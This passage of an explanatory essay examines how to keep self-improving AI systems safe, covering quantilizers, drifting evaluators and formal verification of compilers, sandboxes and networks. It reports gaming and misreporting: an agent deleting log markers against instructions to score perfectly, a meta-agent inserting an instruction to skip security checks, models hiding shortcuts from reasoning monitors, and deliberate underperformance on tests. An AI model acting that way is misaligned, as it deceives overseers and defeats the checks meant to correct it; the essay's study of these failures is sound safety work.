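A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of human edits makes any edit at most 10 times as likely as it was before. If one human edit in 10,000 does serious damage, the quantilizer's edit does so with probability at most 1 in 1,000, however wrong the proxy is. A quantilizer could not produce the extreme-scoring policy in the heavy-tailed example, which made some answers 100 million times as likely. But it also makes less progress. When proxy scores are normally distributed, its pick averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

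This guarantee can weaken quickly over many rounds. Suppose three edits are harmless separately but together disable a permission check. If each has a probability of 1% in its round under the base distribution, the combination has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may make each edit ten times as likely, which raises the probability of the combination to one in a thousand. In general, a sequence of $n$ edits can become up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely. With $q = 0.1$, the bound for a bad outcome with a base probability of one in a million reaches 100% after six rounds.

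If each edit does its harm separately, and the base distribution stays equally safe whatever happened before, the bounds for the rounds add up instead of multiplying. But in recursive self-improvement the successor proposes the next edits. If its own proposal distribution becomes the new base, each round starts from proposals that earlier rounds have already pushed towards the proxy. To keep the bounds additive, the developer has to return to the trusted human distribution every round, and the system then cannot benefit from having become better at proposing edits.

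### Gaming in working systems

An early example came from a 2025 side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers asked the system to reduce the agent's false claims of having used a tool. The check for such claims relied on markers in the agent's records. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told not to do, and left the original problem unsolved. A protected layer would have blocked this particular move by preventing the agent from altering its records.

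Repairing a bad proxy does not necessarily repair the systems already selected with it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which a meta-agent edits both a working agent and its own method of improvement. Researchers planted tasks in the benchmark that an agent could complete more easily by skipping a security check. The meta-agent added a permanent instruction to skip it. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

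Ordinary tests can also miss many changes in behaviour without any manipulation. Pu and colleagues cite a study of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, in which the tests that came with the software rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that altered the agent's behaviour. Test suites that a search program assembled rejected 59.9%, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

Some systems replace tests with a review by another language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose proposed changes go through this kind of review. In six logged cases, the reviewer approved a change that then lowered measured performance, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer had judged only the text of the change. A later test caught all six, and the earlier version was restored each time. The paper also points out that a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better than the first two,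 or may only be better tailored to the reviewer.

### Measuring drift directly

A developer might try to measure goal drift and stop the system when it exceeds a limit. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a "Goal Drift Index" for this purpose. The index combines changes in the outputs' meaning (weight 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers had an eight-billion-parameter language model revise its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each.

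The quality score rose by 18.3% on programming tasks and by 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. The index averaged 0.335, below the limit of 0.44. It tended to rise slightly over the rounds, with an upward trend in 68 of the 189 tasks. All 170 violations of the rules for outputs occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of them were fabrications.

The violations are more informative than the index, which measures how much the outputs change rather than whether the goal does. The index rises more when a model corrects a wrong answer than when it adds a small false claim to a good one. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of drift, but they had only 54 observations from 18 tasks. Their paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%. A low value of this index is therefore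 weak evidence that a system has kept its goal.

### Evaluators that change along with the system

A fixed benchmark loses value as agents improve, so some researchers let the evaluator evolve too. This undermines the $2\varepsilon$ argument, which compares all versions by the same measure. If the incumbent scored 60 under the old evaluator and the candidate scores 70 under a new one, the ten-point gain may come entirely from a more lenient evaluator. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, cautions that gains do not necessarily show that an evolved metric is valid.

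In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that develops its skills and its metric together. The metric combines small detectors, each looking for one kind of flaw in an output. The system adjusts the combination until it agrees with ten reference examples, and the researchers then check it against unseen examples. Across programming, database queries and report writing, the system achieved 88–110% of the improvement it made with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

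The reference examples were essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to them, it degenerated and no longer detected anything useful. The system also learned to game the scoring of reports. An independent judge noticed this, and the researchers fixed it by adding one more detector. After the fix, another judge preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which also evolves agents and evaluators together, cites this work as evidence that fixed reference points keep a metric reliable.

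Ten examples provide only limited information, though, and the gaming was discovered here because somebody had set up an outside judge. Pu and colleagues mention a case without one, in which a model's reviews of its own kind of code became more favourable while the code got worse. Gong and colleagues suggest rescoring saved versions to separate changes in the evaluator from changes in the system. If the old incumbent also gets 70 under the new evaluator, the candidate has not improved on it.

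### Training that hides the problem

The measure can also be based on a model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training each time its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying an expected test result into the code. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. A gate that counts these mentions would record an improvement in both cases.

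For example, suppose the model takes 20 shortcuts in 100 tasks both before and after the training, but mentions all of them before and only five afterwards. The count falls by 75% even though the model behaves no better, and the developer can no longer find most of the shortcuts by reading the reasoning. To learn whether the penalty worked, someone has to check the code itself for shortcuts.

A score can also mislead when a model performs below its ability. Pu and colleagues note that induced underperformance can distort measured capability, and underperformance could also distort scores when a model writes tests instead of taking them. Good results on ordinary programming tasks would not rule this out, since the model may still be careless when writing tests.

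This would matter for self-improvement wherever an AI system helps build the tests for its successor. If a model writes a safety evaluation less carefully than it could, the evaluation will miss more problems, so the successor will get a better score.

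## Proving properties of the software in the loop

A developer can judge some parts of the loop without a score. Much of the loop is ordinary software, such as the sandbox that confines the coding agent and the compiler that builds each new version. *Formal verification* means producing a proof, which a computer can check, that a program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of a property in logic or code. The proof covers every input within the specification's scope, not just the inputs that somebody tested.

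### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) proposes compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. Programmers have used compilers to build better versions of the same compilers for decades, and correctness has an unusually clear definition for a compiler: the machine code must do what the source code prescribes.

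Let $\mathrm{Beh}(p)$ be the behaviour of program $p$, meaning the output it gives for each input, and let $e(s)$ be the machine code that a compiler $e$ produces from source code $s$. Then $e$ is correct if

$$\mathrm{Beh}(e(s))=\mathrm{Beh}(s)\quad\text{for every source program } s.$$

The compiler also has source code, $c$. Suppose someone has proved that any program that behaves like $c$ is a correct compiler. Each version $e_n$ of the compiler compiles $c$ to produce the next, so $e_{n+1}=e_n(c)$.

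1. If $e_n$ is correct, then $e_n(c)$ behaves like $c$, because the definition covers every source program, including the compiler's own.
2. Any program that behaves like $c$ is a correct compiler, so $e_{n+1}$ is correct.
3. If $e_0$ is correct, it follows by induction that every later version is correct too.

One proof therefore covers an endless series of successors. No version has to assume that its own proofs or its successor's are sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here.

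The theorem does not establish that any version is *better*, since a correct compiler can produce very slow code. The developer still has to measure speed. With an ordinary compiler, the improvement also stops almost at once. Since $e_0$ and $e_1$ behave alike, they translate $c$ into the same machine code, and $e_2$ is identical to $e_1$. Chlipala therefore wants a compiler that searches through many alternative translations, using many processors in parallel. A faster version can search further in the same time and may find a better translation of itself. (For such a compiler, $\mathrm{Beh}(c)$ is a set of permitted outputs, and each version has to stay within that set.)

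If the system also rewrites $c$, for instance to add a new optimisation, the old proof no longer applies and the new source needs its own. Nobody has built the full combination yet. A verified compiler called CakeML can compile itself, but CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot, because it translates C and is written in the language of Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

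### What the proof leaves to trust

Step 3 assumes that the first executable is correct, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how this assumption can fail. An attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and inserts the same change whenever it compiles itself. The attacker installs the compiled result, then restores the original source. Every later version then contains the backdoor, although no source code shows it. A proof about $c$ would still be valid, but it would not rule out the backdoor.

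A proof about a program's machine code removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it. CakeML's developers obtained such a proof for their compiler by running it on its own source inside a proof assistant. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers an entire Linux process running an ordinary x86 program.

Somebody still has to trust the specification, and Chlipala gives two examples of how an apparently complete one can fail. Suppose an email server must return all of an employee's messages, in any order. A server that chooses the order based on the boss's inbox meets this specification but leaks the boss's secrets. Even if the specification fixes the order, the server's response time may still depend on the boss's inbox. Compilers have the first problem too, because a compiler's specification has to leave open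 which of many correct translations it picks.

Chlipala suggests a menu of fully determined behaviours, each safe, from which the system picks exactly one, so it can surprise people only once. This works well for secrets and timing, where a designer can state which information must not influence the choice.

A proof about software also assumes that the processor behaves like the mathematical model used in the proof. The usual models leave out the timing effects that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited. The proof checker is a smaller worry because it is a short program, and several independent checkers can verify the same proof.

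Verification works very well within its scope. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and found errors in every one. The errors in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, were in parts that the proof did not cover. Six processor-years of testing revealed none in the proved parts.

### The falling cost of proof

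Until recently, few projects had the labor for this kind of proof. CompCert's took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with such a proof. That is about 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

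Language models have removed much of this labour. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann explains that proof suits them well because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces, and the model tries again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent, given whole lemmas, got better results than software designed to guide a model through a proof.

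Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such project on existing software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to programs in search of crashes. Each of these tests was automatically turned into a specification, and Claude had to prove that no input could make the test program crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. During the project, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

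The new proofs took fewer resources than the seL4 proof, but they also establish less. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The new proofs mostly establish that programs do not crash, so a library could still compute the wrong answer every time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope: 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of RISC-V processors and Linux.

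Other projects show that AI-written proofs can cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messenger's encryption library, for example that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. For *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents wrote 1.6 million lines to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. They also wrote most of the intermediate specifications. If two of these conflict, the proof of the top-level theorem fails, so people can concentrate on that theorem.

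The most striking examples come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. It settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

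### What cheap proof changes for a gate

The Riemann proof also shows how a gate could handle a certificate far too long for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that the community certified the result within about a day by establishing four facts.

1. The statement was right. It was already part of Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof.
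2. The 17 million lines compiled without errors, on dozens of people's computers.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the vetted statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof was valid. Several checkers accepted it, two of which come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, because a Lean source file can run code during compilation, and malicious code might interfere with the check. A self-improving system needs this precaution even more, since its proposer may benefit from deceiving the gate. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished in less than 28 minutes.

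Requiring a proof before a rewrite is therefore no longer impractical in itself. The Gödel machine was too slow to be practical largely because it searched for proofs almost blindly. A developer could now require the coding agent to write, with every new tool, a proof that the tool never writes outside the project's folder. The gate would check the proof in a few minutes.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, the developer must still decide what to prove. Suppose the specification for the agent's file editor requires only that every edited file be valid Python. An empty file is valid Python, so an editor that deletes everything in the file can be proven to meet this specification. The specification should have required the editor to make the requested change and leave every other line unchanged.

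*Vero* (2026), a benchmark on which agents write whole programs together with their proofs, reports that agents can avoid an algorithm that is hard to verify by writing a simpler one that meets the same specification. This is fine if the specification covers everything that matters. But if the developer chose the harder algorithm for its speed and forgot to specify speed, the proof will not show that the new program is slower.

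In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software whose proofs all passed, but two parts of it did not follow the published standards. One was an encoder for the FrodoKEM encryption scheme, and the other derived a key with its parts transposed. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review caught these errors. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out another gap that arises when a model rewrites a program in Lean and then proves things about the rewritten version. The proofs apply to the original only if the two versions match.

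These problems get worse if a self-improving system can edit the specification, since weakening a theorem is much easier than proving it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". In the paper's setup, the agents could not reach the specifications, and they built verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers so that a solver bug could not let a false claim through. The paper considers the integrity of the specifications, and of the tools that enforce them, the weaker link that remains, so both belong in the protected layer.

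A developer can reduce the work by writing one specification for a whole class of changes. For example, "the new version behaves like the old one" fits any number of optimisations. The company Theorem used this idea in *lf-lean* to translate code from Rocq to Lean. People defined a faithful translation once, and software generated the theorem for each piece of code. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over verification by hand. But a change meant to make the agent behave differently needs a new specification, and those are the changes that make an agent more capable.

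### Guaranteed Safe AI

Everything so far concerns programs and the machines they run on. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending the method to what an AI system does in the world, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may be a proof or a bound on a probability, such as

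$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{the system violates } S)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model and $S$ the specification.

For the coding agent, $W$ might describe what each command does to a company's servers, and $S$ might require that no customer record ever disappear without a backup. The certificate is only as reliable as $W$. If there is a 5% chance that $W$ leaves out something important, such as a script that deletes old backups every night, the risk of losing records can be about 5% even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and better proofs cannot reduce it.

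Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to make this approach work. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, says the original plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme has since narrowed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so fast that it made more sense to build better mathematical tools for them than to develop specialised AI to use those tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists as cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose workflow. Ammann is now the director, with Dalrymple as a technical advisor, and ARIA wants to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity.

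*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project in which researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL aim to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, so that one customer's queries cannot leak to another or bring down the service. Unusually for such a large system, the software has a clean specification, because a language model's next-token probabilities are a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof would guarantee that the server computes this function correctly. It would not guarantee good answers, because their quality depends on the weights, which the proof takes as given.

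### Dickson's objections

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that the larger ambition cannot succeed. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to the physical world requires a model of that world. No model is close to adequate for the threats people worry about most, and no one has a specification of harm. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything dangerous would require a model of how any DNA sequence might affect a human body, and a definition of "dangerous".

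Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. A world model does not have to be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A designer can also choose a cautious specification that avoids the hard question. If the DNA machine may produce only sequences from an approved list, a proof that it does so requires no biology. The machine would then reject many harmless orders, and the people who draw up the list would still have to get the biology right without a proof.

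*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) replies more generally that a proof's boundaries are the conditions under which it means anything, not weaknesses. This is a fair defence of proofs that state their assumptions, but it concedes Dickson's main point. A certificate that an AI system will not harm anyone would need a boundary that includes everything the system can affect, and nobody knows how to define one.

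Dickson's argument is much weaker inside a computer. Processors, unlike the human body, are designed to follow a mathematical description, which is why proofs about seL4 and CompCert have held up so well. ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because of the speed of AI progress, but that is also the field where the argument is weakest. The argument is also weak for a self-improvement loop, as long as the system acts only through software that the developer controls.

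### Proofs about neural networks

The weights of a network are also a mathematical object, so a prover can work on them directly. The usual target is a *local* property, for example that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. A tiny network shows both the method and its difficulty. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

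Suppose the specification is $y\le1.5$. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper limits gives $y\le2$, which is too loose to prove the specification. This sum assumes both neurons can be active at once, which never happens. Splitting the problem at $x=0$ gives a tighter bound. If $x\ge0$, the second neuron is 0 and $y\le1$. If $x\le0$, the first neuron is 0 and again $y\le1$.

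With $n$ such neurons, there can be up to $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so very probably no method is fast on every network. They still verified properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, by splitting into cases only where necessary. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to the pixels of one image. The ball verifier proves something similar for small changes to the weights instead of the input.

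Current language models are far larger, but the number of possible prompts is a bigger problem than the size of the model. A proof that the coding agent will never delete a database without permission has to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ prompts of only 20 tokens, and a proof about the neighbourhood of one prompt doesn't cover any prompt outside it. It is far easier to prove that the sandbox blocks the deletion than to prove that the model will never attempt it.

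### Sorting the parts of the loop

| Part of the loop | Property | Provable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No program writes outside its folder | Yes, for a model of the hardware |
| Access rules | No tool exceeds its agent's permissions | Yes |
| Error-budget ledger | The reserved parts never exceed the total | Yes |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | Yes, relative to set theory |
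| Compiler | Machine code behaves like the source | Yes, for some compilers |
| Model weights | Small input changes leave the answer alone | For small networks or single inputs |
| Model weights | The agent is helpful and keeps its goals | No specification exists |

The first rows match the properties that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving, including isolation, access control and limits on what data can leave a system. It adds that verification can secure large parts of a system but cannot eliminate all risks.

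For the ledger, a short induction shows that the parts reserved under the schedule of Wu and colleagues never add up to more than the error budget. A proof assistant can check this against the ledger's actual code, and can also check that no instruction ever lowers the count of attempts. These proofs cover only the bookkeeping, while the error budget also depends on the gate drawing fresh tasks each time and on those tasks resembling the users' bugs. Whether the tasks resemble the users' bugs is not a property of any program.

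A developer can prove that no candidate can alter the grader or read its answers in advance, but not that the grader rewards the right repairs, because that depends on a judgement about what users want.

Helpfulness has no specification because nobody can write down, for every request, which answers would help. Any substitute formula, such as "the user's tests pass", is another proxy, and proving that the agent satisfies it does not show that the agent is helpful. Chlipala's menu of safe behaviours has the same problem, since the essay supposes that "we may somehow know" that every item on the menu respects human rights.

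Keeping the same goal is even harder to specify. A Gödel machine stores its utility function as code, so a theorem can state that a rewrite leaves the function unchanged. A trained network has no such code, and whatever goal it has is spread across billions of weights that the next round of training will change. Before anyone could prove that the successor has the same goal, they would have to specify which feature of those weights represents it.
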